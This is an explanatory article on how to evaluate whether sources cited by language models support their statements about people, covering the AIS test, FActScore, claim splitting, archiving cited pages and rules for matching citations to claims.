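# Checking whether cited sources support what language models write about people

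## What it means for a source to support a sentence about a person

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can write a biography of almost anyone on request. Many now add citations, which link to web pages where a reader should find the same information. Attribution evaluation means checking whether those pages support the statements that cite them. Unlike fact-checking, which can use any source to determine whether a statement is true, it tests only whether the cited page supports the statement.

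Suppose a language model writes "George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out" and links to Wikipedia's article on Harrison. A reader can check whether the link opens, whether the page is about this George Harrison and his records, and whether they can confirm everything in the sentence from the page. If a paragraph in the article gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, November 1968, but not his age at the time, the reader can work out that he was 25, so the page supports the sentence. If the model had written 26, the link would still open and the page would still be about Harrison, so the reader would notice the error only by calculating his age.

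*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) turned much the same questions into three measures and applied them to research reports by 14 models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, every cited link opened and 94% of citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 48% passed the check of facts against the page. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on that last check, with 77%. The reports were not biographies, and another language model did the judging, so the figures are a poor guide to how often citations about people fail. But they do show that a working link to a relevant page is little guarantee that the page supports the claim.

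People checking sources by hand have found the same gap. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, ran 3,078 articles from its programmes through a detector of AI-written text, and its staff spent a month of 2025 reviewing the 178 it flagged. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that more than two-thirds of the flagged articles contained plausible sentences that cited real, relevant sources, but the information in those sentences was not in the sources. Only 7% of the flagged articles contained invented sources, which the staff had expected to find.

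### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines what it means for a sentence to be supported by a source, which it calls being Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. The informal test is whether the sentence is fair to say with "according to this source" in front of it. Formally, a sentence *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P*, which the system supplies as its source, if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence, reading *s* as of a time *t*.

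A sentence passes only if the source supports all of the information in it. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to fail a sentence that was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even a slight detail. "Harrison, a keen gardener, was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out" therefore fails if the source paragraph doesn't mention gardening, even if it supports everything else.

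A sentence has to be understandable before an evaluator can test it against a source. "He was 25 years old" cannot be tested because nobody can tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" is still incomplete, because he was 25 for only one year and the sentence doesn't specify when. The definition allows the evaluator to fill in missing details from the surrounding text. If the preceding sentences were about Harrison and the album's release, the evaluator uses them to complete the sentence, then tests the completed version. Rewriting a claim so that it can be understood alone is called decontextualisation. If the evaluator cannot recover a clear meaning, the sentence fails whatever the source contains. One of the paper's examples is the reply "the band was The Beatles" in a conversation where no band had been mentioned.

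The time also matters, since biographies are full of phrases like "current chairman". The sentence "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is clear once the reader knows when it is said. Harrison died on 29 November 2001, so an evaluator with that date could confirm the sentence in 2021 but would have had to reject it in 2010.

The definition leaves some room for disagreement, mostly over how much background knowledge a reader may use. Rashkin and colleagues accept reasoning over a source, including arithmetic over several passages, but they also list cases where support is hard to judge. For example, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the sentence says the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know already that those three films are the trilogy. No actual annotator is the "generic hearer" of the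 definition, and two careful annotators can disagree about such a case.

In plain words, then, a source supports a claim if a reader of that source alone could confirm everything in the claim.

### Support, truth and what the model actually used

Support is easy to confuse with two other things, and an example may help to distinguish them. Suppose a model writes a short biography of Tomas Wrede, an invented engineer, and cites a newspaper profile of him throughout.

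- **True but unsupported.** The model writes that Wrede was born in Turku. He was, but the profile covers only his career and has no birthplace in it.
- **False but supported.** The profile credits Wrede with a bridge that a colleague designed. The model repeats the mistake and cites the profile. "According to the profile, Wrede designed the bridge" is an accurate report of an inaccurate article.
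- **Supported, though the source was never used.** The model picked up Wrede's professorship during training and writes it down from memory. It then cites the profile, which happens to mention the professorship.

The Turku sentence shows that an unsupported claim is not necessarily wrong. The lack of support still matters because a reader who has only the profile cannot tell the true birthplace from an invented one. Wiki Education's staff drew the same conclusion about the articles they reviewed.

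The "according to" test is designed to accept the bridge example. Rashkin and colleagues don't judge whether a statement is true. They take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures. Liu, Zhang and Liang applied the test to the web pages that four AI search engines cited in early 2023. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, they argue that truth is difficult to judge for all but the simplest claims, whereas a reader who can easily check the source can decide whether to trust the statement. This division of labour seems reasonable, as long as nobody reports a high support score as a high rate of truth.

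The professorship raises the question of citation faithfulness, or whether the model used the cited source to produce the sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for a faithful citation: the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. By this definition, a source can support a sentence without being faithfully cited. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already known the answer and found a match. The output is the same either way, so comparing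 the sentence with the source can't show which happened. A shallow search for a match can also produce a visible error, as when the model cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

Post-rationalisation accounted for up to 57% of citations in Wallat and colleagues' experiment, and *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) found that training search agents to give verifiably correct answers did not reduce it.

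### How a model comes to cite a page

In the usual form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component looks up the request, and the model writes from the retrieved pages, adding citation markers as it goes. Alternatively, the model can draft the biography from what it learned in training, and a second step then searches for a source for each statement and attaches it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Among the approaches that draw on outside documents, 58% retrieve documents before writing and 18% attach sources afterwards. In most of the others, the user supplies the documents. A model can also cite from memory without searching, and Wallat and colleagues note that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links and made-up titles that way.

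Wallat and colleagues call citations attached afterwards unfaithful by design, because the sentence is written before the source is found. Citing while writing makes faithfulness possible but doesn't guarantee it. Yet Saxena and Gaur (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, recommend attaching or verifying citations after drafting for high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision is critical. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Saxena and Gaur were weighing how much of a text gets a citation against how often the citation is correct, and a source found afterwards can still support a sentence.

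### Wikipedia's rule

The idea that readers should be able to check each statement against its source is much older than chatbots with citations. Liu and colleagues took the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia, where it is one of the three core content policies. Under the policy's 2024 wording, editors may not add something, even if they are sure it is true, unless a reliable source has already published it. Whoever adds the material has the burden of proof, and the cited source must "directly support" it, meaning that the information is explicitly present in the source. An earlier version of the policy had the motto "verifiability, not truth". Editors who check a citation and do not find the information can tag the sentence "failed verification" or delete it.

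Wikipedia's standard is similar to the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues, but not identical. Wikipedia requires a reliable source, one with a reputation for checking facts, and the test does not. Wikipedia also allows less inference, since editors may not combine several sources to advance a conclusion of their own.

404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reported that on 20 March 2026 the volunteer editors of English Wikipedia prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles, with a few exceptions, on the grounds that such text often violates the site's core content policies. Wiki Education now asks participants whose writing its detector flags to go through their text and quote the source paragraph that supports each claim. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), participants may keep their text if they can do this,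 but otherwise may not publish it again.

### Why biographies

Researchers who want to test whether a model's statements are accurate often ask it for biographies, because a life can be described in small facts that are easy to check. The short Wikipedia paragraph about Harrison that Rashkin and colleagues use gives his dates of birth and death, his nationality, several occupations, his band, his role in it, and the title and release date of an album, all in two sentences. People also differ enormously in fame. A model may have seen thousands of pages about a Beatle and two about a provincial judge, so making the same request about many people can show what happens when less has been written about a person.

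Mistakes about people also do a kind of harm that mistakes about running times do not. Wikipedia has long treated them as a special case. Editors may tag an ordinary unsourced sentence and wait, but under its policy on biographies of living persons, they should remove contentious, poorly sourced material immediately and without discussion, even when it is flattering.

Some of the people concerned have complained publicly or gone to court. According to a letter from Marsha Blackburn's Senate office, Google's model Gemma, when asked about the senator, invented an accusation of sexual misconduct during a 1987 campaign that never took place, and supplied links to supposed news stories about it. The links led to error pages and unrelated articles, so anyone who clicked them could have noticed a problem. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*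 (2026) reported that in July 2026 Google failed to get the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false AI statements dismissed.

In a third case, the disputed statement itself used the words of the "according to" test. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 Google stated he "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia". He also alleges that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. Keene has not yet proved any of this in court. If he is right, the source was real and about him, and a reader who trusted the name "Wikipedia" without opening the article would have believed he was in prison for life.

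## Choosing the people, the prompts and the evidence

Before judging any sentences, an evaluator has to decide whose biographies to request, how to word the request and what evidence to check the answers against. The choice of evidence matters most because it determines what the final percentage means.

### The cited page or a chosen reference

An evaluator can check each claim against the page the model cited, or ignore the citations and compare every claim with a trusted reference, usually Wikipedia. Checking the cited page shows whether readers can confirm a sentence by following its link. Using a trusted reference measures factual precision, the share of claims that the reference supports, and works even on a biography with no citations.

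The same sentence can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose that Tomas Wrede, the invented engineer, has a thorough Wikipedia article. The claim that he was born in Turku, which the newspaper profile leaves out, then fails the cited-source check but passes against Wikipedia. The claim about his colleague's bridge passes the cited-source check but fails against Wikipedia. A true detail that only the newspaper printed also fails against Wikipedia, even though the model made no error.

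So neither percentage can replace the other, and the presence of a citation can't replace either. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked biographies by PerplexityAI, a search engine that answers in prose and adds citations. Of the sentences that Wikipedia supported, 36.0% had a citation, compared with 37.6% of those it didn't support. A reader who took citations as a sign of accuracy would therefore have done no better than by guessing. Min and colleagues didn't check whether the cited pages supported the sentences.

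An evaluator with enough time can do both checks. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research reports, has a model open the cited links first and search further only if necessary. It is best to record the two results separately, because another website may confirm a sentence that the cited source doesn't support.

The reference can be a set of previously collected facts instead of an encyclopedia. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) used sets of facts that earlier researchers had collected about 524 computer scientists, and measured how many of those facts were consistent with biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because this method starts from the collected facts, it misses an invented prize unless one of those facts conflicts with it.

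### FActScore and the biography test

The biography test comes from FActScore, a method Min and colleagues introduced. They used Wikipedia as the reference because it covers people well and rarely contradicts itself.

The researchers sampled 183 people with Wikipedia articles from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. To avoid choosing mostly celebrities or mostly unknowns, they sorted candidates into five levels of fame and four world regions, then drew evenly from the 20 combinations. They measured fame by how often the person came up in Wikipedia or how many views the person's article had, whichever was larger. They used the larger number because either one alone could make someone look too obscure, for example when a page title didn't match the name. "Very rare" meant a value below 100, and "very frequent" meant 100,000 or more.

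Min and colleagues gave the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by the person's name, to three commercial systems: InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which answered from memory, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web. They set aside refusals. Annotators then split each remaining biography into claims, and freelance fact-checkers marked each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the person. The work cost about $4 per biography.

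For a response *y* and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

*f*(*y*) = (number of claims in *y* that *C* supports) ÷ (number of claims in *y*)

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answered. If one biography has 20 supported claims out of 40 and another has 9 out of 10, the FActScore is the average of 50% and 90%, or 70%. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so they lower the score. Refusals drop out, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about people it knows little about.

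Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting the first and third, with some exceptions. For example, the article on Tim Fischer, a former Australian ambassador to the Holy See, gave his starting year as 2009 in the text and 2008 in a table. Equal weighting is harder to defend for writing about people, since inventing a murder conviction lowers a model's score exactly as much as getting a middle name wrong.

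| System | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

These figures are too old to judge current models by, but they show some interesting patterns. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's score also fell by half, even though it searches the web. All three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography than at the beginning, perhaps because biographies start with nationality and profession, the facts that appear most often in training data.

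Paying people to check thousands of biographies is expensive, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version, in which InstructGPT splits the text into claims and another model judges them. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt it with open models that anyone can download. They rescored existing biographies by ten language models, and their scores had a correlation of over 0.99 with the originals but were much lower. GPT-4 scored 50.1%, where the two original automated versions had given it 73.1% and 59.9%. Because the biographies were the same, the drop of 10 to 23 points came from changing the models that split and judged them, along with those models' instructions. FActScore can therefore rank models tested with the same set-up, but comparing percentages from different set-ups is risky.

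### Gaps in the evidence

No reference contains every true fact about a person, so checking against Wikipedia penalises some claims that are correct. To estimate how many, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for evidence of 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about rare or very rare people and that Wikipedia didn't support. They found support for three. One was that the campaigner Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which was missing from Wikipedia but listed on Google Books.

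They concluded that Wikipedia's coverage was good enough. That may have been fair for ChatGPT in 2023, but the sample was small, and three out of 30 claims is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%. A system that searches the web can also find many true details that aren't in Wikipedia. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), precision on biographies dropped by about 20 points when the person's Wikipedia article replaced web search results.

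Even when Wikipedia is the only source, the evaluator has to decide which articles to check. The article on the newspaper *Românul* mentions Zamfir Arbore's work there, but the article on him does not, and one of the fact-checkers wrongly marked the claim as unsupported. The automated FActScore searches only the person's own article, so it would be prone to the same mistake.

FActScore also uses the label "not supported" both for claims that Wikipedia contradicts and for claims that it doesn't mention. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, but Wikipedia gave the date as November 2020. PerplexityAI also wrote that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her Wikipedia article nor the film's mentioned this.

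In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) keep these cases apart. They had three language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, on people and other subjects, and checked up to ten claims from each article in a sample. A judge model marks each claim as supported, refuted or insufficient, where "insufficient" means that the evidence doesn't settle it. The evidence is either the subject's Wikipedia article or up to three pages from a list of 133 vetted websites. The search for evidence uses only the subject's name, so the wording of a claim can't bias it towards pages that agree with the claim, but it may miss the one page that confirms a particular detail.

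In a random sample of articles that GPT-5-mini wrote on subjects Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2% and was insufficient to judge 30.5%. How reliable the model looks depends almost entirely on how the evaluator treats that last group. It scores 68% if those claims count as failures and 97% if the evaluator leaves them out.

Saeed and Razniewski argue that the shortfall comes from poor coverage and not from invention. As the articles moved further from the starting topic, the share of refuted claims stayed at 2% or less, while the share of insufficient ones rose from 4% to 43%. But invented details about obscure subjects would produce the same figures, because Wikipedia would seldom contain anything to contradict them. They are more cautious in their later paper on the project's website, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), where they acknowledge that the evidence can't distinguish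 little-known facts from plausible inventions. The paper also includes an example of how much the results depend on the reference. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and left six unsettled, while the vetted websites supported five of those six.

A model can also help by marking statements that its evidence doesn't cover. Li, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Generation*, test for this with BioKaLMA, a set of 1,085 entries about people who lived between 1950 BC and AD 2001. Each entry has questions about one or more people and a list of the facts needed to answer them, 6.8 on average. The model receives part of Wikidata's knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a link between two items, such as "Artemisia Gentileschi – place of birth – Rome". It answers in prose and cites individual facts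 from the graph. If it writes something that the graph doesn't contain, it should add a "not applicable" mark instead of a citation. In the paper's example, the answer has a citation for Gentileschi's birth in Rome and a "not applicable" mark after her date of birth.

Li and colleagues then removed one, two or three of the needed facts from the graph. They knew what was missing, which is never true of the open web, so they could check whether the marked sentences contained those facts. Only about 15% of the removed facts appeared in marked sentences, however many were removed.

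The test can't show whether the other 85% of cases were unmarked guesses, because the model got credit only if it supplied the missing fact from memory and marked it. Leaving the fact out also counted as a failure, although an omission is much less likely to mislead a reader than an unmarked guess. Anyone using the method should count omissions and unmarked claims separately. Removing three facts from the graph did not lead to many invented citations, as about 94% of citations still matched an entry in the graph.

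### Which people, and how to ask about them

Models are less accurate about obscure people, so the average for a mixed sample depends on who is in it as well as on the model. Sampling evenly by fame, as Min and colleagues did, makes it easy to compare famous people with obscure ones. It doesn't show what a typical user would get, because users presumably don't spread their questions so evenly. Studies should therefore report a separate result for each level of fame, along with the cut-offs, because papers define the levels differently. *SpanUQ* (2026) puts everyone with fewer than 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month in its lowest group, whereas the lowest group in FActScore stops at 100.

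Newer models still do worse on obscure subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which covered rivers, natural disasters and cars rather than people, GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 out of 1 on well-known subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on obscure ones.

FActScore's sample leaves out anyone without a Wikipedia article. A cited-source check can include such people, and probably should, because readers have few other ways to check a statement about a town councillor or private citizen.

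It also makes sense to include both living and dead people and to report on them separately. Facts about the dead mostly stay the same, but the best sources may exist only in print. Living people change jobs, remarry and win appeals, so an accurate page about them can go out of date. The law also treats the two groups differently. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a generated biography of an identifiable person is personal data, and a European Data Protection Board task force stated in 2024 that the duty of accuracy applies to such text. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025) notes that privacy rules generally don't protect the dead. An evaluator who publishes the raw biographies of living people also spreads any false accusations in them, which is a good reason to redact the accusations first.

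If the prompt contains only a name, the model may write about a different person from the one the evaluator intended. When asked about John Estes, PerplexityAI described the actor William Estes, and the fact-checkers had to mark every claim as irrelevant. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained material unrelated to the person, often copied from poor search results. About 1% of ChatGPT's biographies contained unrelated material.

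The evaluator's own search can go wrong in the same way. When several Wikidata entries share a name, Li and colleagues pick the one whose neighbouring facts best match the question, which should distinguish the actress Anne Hathaway from Shakespeare's wife. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that their system can merge two subjects with the same name. The safest course is to attach a Wikidata identifier, or some other fixed record, to each person before generating any text, and to include a short description in the prompt, such as "the bridge engineer Tomas Wrede". An evaluator measuring how often a model confuses one person with another can use the bare name, but should keep those results separate.

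The wording of the request affects the results in other ways too. Li and colleagues wrote a general and a more specific version of each question. GPT-4's combined score for citing the needed facts was 35.6 out of 100 on the general questions and 39.4 on the specific ones. To compare people or models fairly, an evaluator should use the same wording throughout and ask for citations explicitly. The evaluator should also record the exact prompt, the date, the model version, whether web search was on, and every refusal.

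### Saving the page as it stood

Suppose the newspaper corrects its profile of Wrede and removes the mention of the bridge. Anyone checking the citation a year later would mark the model's sentence as unsupported, although the page supported it when the model cited it. An evaluator who chooses the reference can simply use a fixed copy, as the automated FActScore does with English Wikipedia from 1 April 2023. To check pages the model cited, the evaluator has to save each page as soon as the model has produced the biography.

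Cited pages can change or disappear before they are checked. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) describes a 2017 study of doctoral theses in which 23% of references led to dead links and about half led to pages whose content had changed.

Evaluators usually fall back on the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages, but it is becoming less dependable for news. Lozo (2026) reported in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* that large publishers were stopping it from saving their pages so that AI companies couldn't train on the copies. The Internet Archive's *FAQ* (2026) on the subject lists a Nieman Journalism Lab article about more than 340 local news outlets that limit the Archive's access. Local papers are often the only source on obscure people,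 so evaluators need to save their own copies of pages, with the full text, the URL and the time of saving.

Some cited pages will be unavailable from the start. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) sorts links into live, dead with an archived copy, dead with no archived copy, and unknown, and treats a dead link with no archived copy as probably invented. Across ten models and research agents, 5–18% of links failed to open, and 3–13% also had no archived copy. But the archive has never saved every page, so a real article that disappears can look invented. This will happen more often as more publishers block the archive.

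In a later experiment by Rao and colleagues, 10–20% of links fell into the unknown group, mainly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. When they tried 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked, so it is worth having a person try a link before giving up on it.

| Problem | What to try | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Paywall | A subscription or library access | How much of the page the evaluator could read |
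| Printed source | A library copy or scan | Edition and page number, and whether anyone looked at it |
| Vanished page | An archived copy from around the date of the citation | The date of the copy, or that none exists |
| Site that blocks automated tools | An ordinary browser | The error message and the result of the manual attempt |

If none of this works, the claim is uncheckable rather than unsupported. The evaluation in *Nomad* (2026) likewise marks a claim as "unverifiable" when it can't retrieve any of the cited content. Dropping such claims would distort the sample. Saeed and Razniewski found no usable web evidence for 28.2% of the subjects that were missing from Wikipedia, and warn that this may tilt their results towards better-documented subjects. Counting the uncheckable claims at each level of fame would show how far a sample of people is tilted in the same way.

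## Splitting a biography into claims and matching them to citations

After generating the biographies and saving the cited pages, the evaluator splits each biography into claims and matches each claim to a citation before judging support. Splitting is necessary because one sentence can contain several facts, and its source may support only some of them. The evaluator also has to decide how much text each citation covers, since a citation at the end of a paragraph may apply to the whole paragraph or only the last sentence.

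### From one sentence to several claims

Suppose a model writes this about Tomas Wrede, the invented engineer: "Born in Turku in 1948, he studied engineering in Helsinki and became city engineer of Tampere in 1987." The table lists the four claims in this sentence, each rewritten so that a reader can understand it on its own.

| Claim | Decontextualised claim |
|---|---|
| He was born in Turku. | The bridge engineer Tomas Wrede was born in Turku. |
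| He was born in 1948. | The bridge engineer Tomas Wrede was born in 1948. |
| He studied engineering in Helsinki. | The bridge engineer Tomas Wrede studied engineering in Helsinki. |
| He became city engineer of Tampere in 1987. | The bridge engineer Tomas Wrede became city engineer of Tampere in 1987. |

If the newspaper profile describes Wrede's studies and his post but not his birth, it supports two of the four claims. A single verdict on the whole sentence would be "unsupported" and would not show which two claims lacked support.

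Methods differ in how finely they split a text. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, cite averages from 20 claims per biography with one method to 33 with another. Very fine splitting can lose the connection between facts. Suppose the evaluator splits the last claim into "he became city engineer of Tampere" and "he took up a post in 1987". A page saying that Wrede became a lecturer in 1987 and city engineer in 1991 would support both, even though the model's sentence is wrong. The method in *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifiers attached to the basic fact. Similarly, it makes sense to keep an office and its date together in biographies.

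Language models now do most of the splitting, and they are fairly good at it, although a second run may produce a different list. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had split from 15 answers, some of them biographies. One claim misstated the original, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and the model had left out three others. *VetScore* (2026) reports mostly minor faults in 11 of 120 passages from answers about animal health.

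### How much context to add

Replacing a pronoun with a name often isn't enough to identify the person. In one of Gunjal and Durrett's examples, a claim about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim says only "Ann Jansson", a page about another woman of that name could seem to confirm it. The same error can occur in a citation check when a model cites a page about someone else with the same name.

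Adding too much context causes the opposite problem. Suppose the last claim about Wrede becomes "Tomas Wrede, who was born in Turku in 1948, became city engineer of Tampere in 1987". The profile confirms the appointment but not the place and year of birth, so the claim now fails because of details the evaluator added.

Gunjal and Durrett call a claim with the right amount of context a molecular fact. It has to meet two criteria:

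- **Decontextuality.** Read alone, the claim means what it meant in the original text, and identifies the same people and events.
- **Minimality.** Of all the rewrites that achieve this, it is the one that the largest number of documents would fully support.

By the second criterion, "the rugby player Jason Martin" is better than "Jason Martin, the former North Queensland Cowboys player", because more pages about him will mention his sport than that club.

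In the first step of their method, GPT-4 Turbo identifies the claim's main subject and judges from memory whether several people share that name. If so, it picks a kind of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or birth year, and then rewrites the claim using that detail. Relying on the model's memory will probably miss obscure namesakes. An evaluator who has already attached a short description to each person can use that instead.

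Gunjal and Durrett ran one test for each kind of error. To measure the harm from too much context, they took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and had a model write articles that left out one of the added details. They then looked for claims that failed only because of the addition, and checked those by hand. This happened to 1.7% of claims with a strict rewriting prompt from SAFE, an earlier fact-checking system, and to 9.6% with a simpler prompt. At those rates, a biography with 40 claims would have between less than one and about four false failures.

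The test for too little context used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A checking model compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of all the namesakes. It got credit only if its verdict matched the human verdict and was based on the right person's page.

| Version of the claim | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims | Average length |
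|---|---|---|---|
| As split | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 words |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 words |
| SAFE prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 words |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 words |

Any added context helped, but the simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy. Part of the evidence for molecular facts is therefore a small hand check of 25 claims, which found the right amount of context in 52% of molecular facts, 24% of the SAFE versions and 16% of the simple ones. Even with molecular facts, the checking model accepted 61% of the unsupported claims. However, it was given pages about several people with the same name, while a citation check usually has only one or two pages.

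### Keeping the claim and its context apart

A longer claim also makes it unclear which part to judge. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) avoids this by keeping two versions of every claim. In one request, a language model splits a sentence into claims and returns each one both in its short form and with context added. The checker then receives the source and both versions, with instructions to judge the short one and use the long one only to understand it.

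One example is a biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The short claim, "He began his wrestling career", is true. The longer version adds that Guerrera is also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui, who is a different wrestler. The longer version failed when checked alone, but the short claim passed when the two were checked together.

Wanner and colleagues tried several combinations of splitting, adding context and checking on the same biographies by 12 language models, from the data Min and colleagues released with FActScore. Plain split claims scored 33.0% on average, and the paired versions scored 51.6%. The highest score, 61.5%, came from adding context to each sentence before splitting it, then showing the checker the full sentence alongside each claim. Evaluators should therefore report how they prepared the claims.

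Missing names explain much of the difference. When the checker judged the longer versions of the claims instead of the short ones, about 16% changed from unsupported to supported, and only about 3% changed the other way. In nearly half of the claims that became supported, the longer version had replaced a pronoun with a name.

A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, though, and Wanner and colleagues compared the scores with each other rather than with human verdicts. In one of their examples of success, the claim that Prince Daniel belongs to the Swedish royal family passed after the model added that he is a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. The original claim is true, but the addition is false, because Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law.

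The paired method still seems the best choice for checking citations, because it doesn't require the source to support details added to a claim. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) used it to split 1,485 Wikipedia articles about people, and showed their annotators both versions of each claim.

### Which sentences a citation covers

The usual rule is to give each claim all the citations of the sentence it came from, then check whether those sources together support it. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule. If a sentence about Wrede cites a parish register and the newspaper profile, either source may support the claim about his birthplace.

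The harder question is what to do with sentences that have no citation. Suppose the model writes three sentences and puts one citation, to the profile, at the end:

"Tomas Wrede was born in Turku. He studied engineering in Helsinki. He became city engineer of Tampere in 1987. [1]"

A strict rule applies the citation only to the last sentence. Under backward attribution, it applies to all the preceding uncited sentences in the passage as well. The profile covers Wrede's studies and post but not his birthplace, so the verdicts are:

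| Sentence | Strict rule | Backward attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Turku | No citation | Unsupported |
| Studied in Helsinki | No citation | Supported |
| City engineer in 1987 | Supported | Supported |

Switching to backward attribution can make a model look better or worse, depending on which sentences the evaluator counts. The share with support rises from one third to two thirds if the evaluator counts all sentences, but falls from 100% to two thirds if the evaluator counts only those the citation covers.

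Onweller and colleagues use backward attribution because language models often give one reference for several related statements. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, used the strict rule for their main results on answers to medical questions, then tested a looser one that let each citation cover up to five preceding sentences that made a claim, stopping at the previous citation. For GPT-4.1 mini, which sometimes put all its citations at the end of an answer, the share of claim sentences with a citation rose from 49.6% to 86.3%. For 11 of the 14 models, the share changed by less than three percentage points.

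Those models had instructions to cite a source for every claim. An evaluator can therefore avoid much of the problem, at least with recent models, by asking for a citation after each sentence. That doesn't help with existing text. Walden and colleagues point out that real writers often cite a source once at the start of a paragraph, or group several citations at the end.

Backward attribution fails when the citation comes first and the uncited sentences follow it. *DEER* (Han, Kim et al., 2025) uses a language model to find the earlier sentences that an uncited sentence depends on, and gives that sentence their citations. In the paper's example, a sentence about solar cell efficiency has a citation, and the next sentence, which explains the improvement, gets the same one. A later claim that the panels can survive a hurricane doesn't depend on any earlier sentence, so it gets no citation.

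An inherited citation is only a candidate, and Han and colleagues count the claim as supported only if the source confirms it. This protects against wrongly passing a claim, but a sentence that never relied on the source can still be wrongly counted as unsupported by its citation when it should count as uncited.

No rule for matching claims to citations can establish which claims each citation is meant to support, so an evaluator should choose a rule before looking at the results and record "no citation" separately from "unsupported". It also helps to score a sample under a second rule. If the results differ much, most of the apparent difference between two models may come from where their citations are placed.

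### Sentences that need no source

A model shouldn't be penalized for leaving out citations that aren't needed. "His career can be divided into three periods" may only introduce the paragraphs that follow, and a closing sentence may repeat facts already cited. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) use a model to remove sentences that need no citation before they check the rest. Han and colleagues sort claims into six types and check only three: claims with their own citation, claims that inherit one from the same paragraph, and claims that inherit one from an earlier paragraph.

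Sorting sentences into those that need checking and those that don't also introduces errors. The best model that Wan and colleagues tested reached 84.2% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups. The test used descriptions of videos, and the model had to judge whether a viewer could observe what each sentence described.

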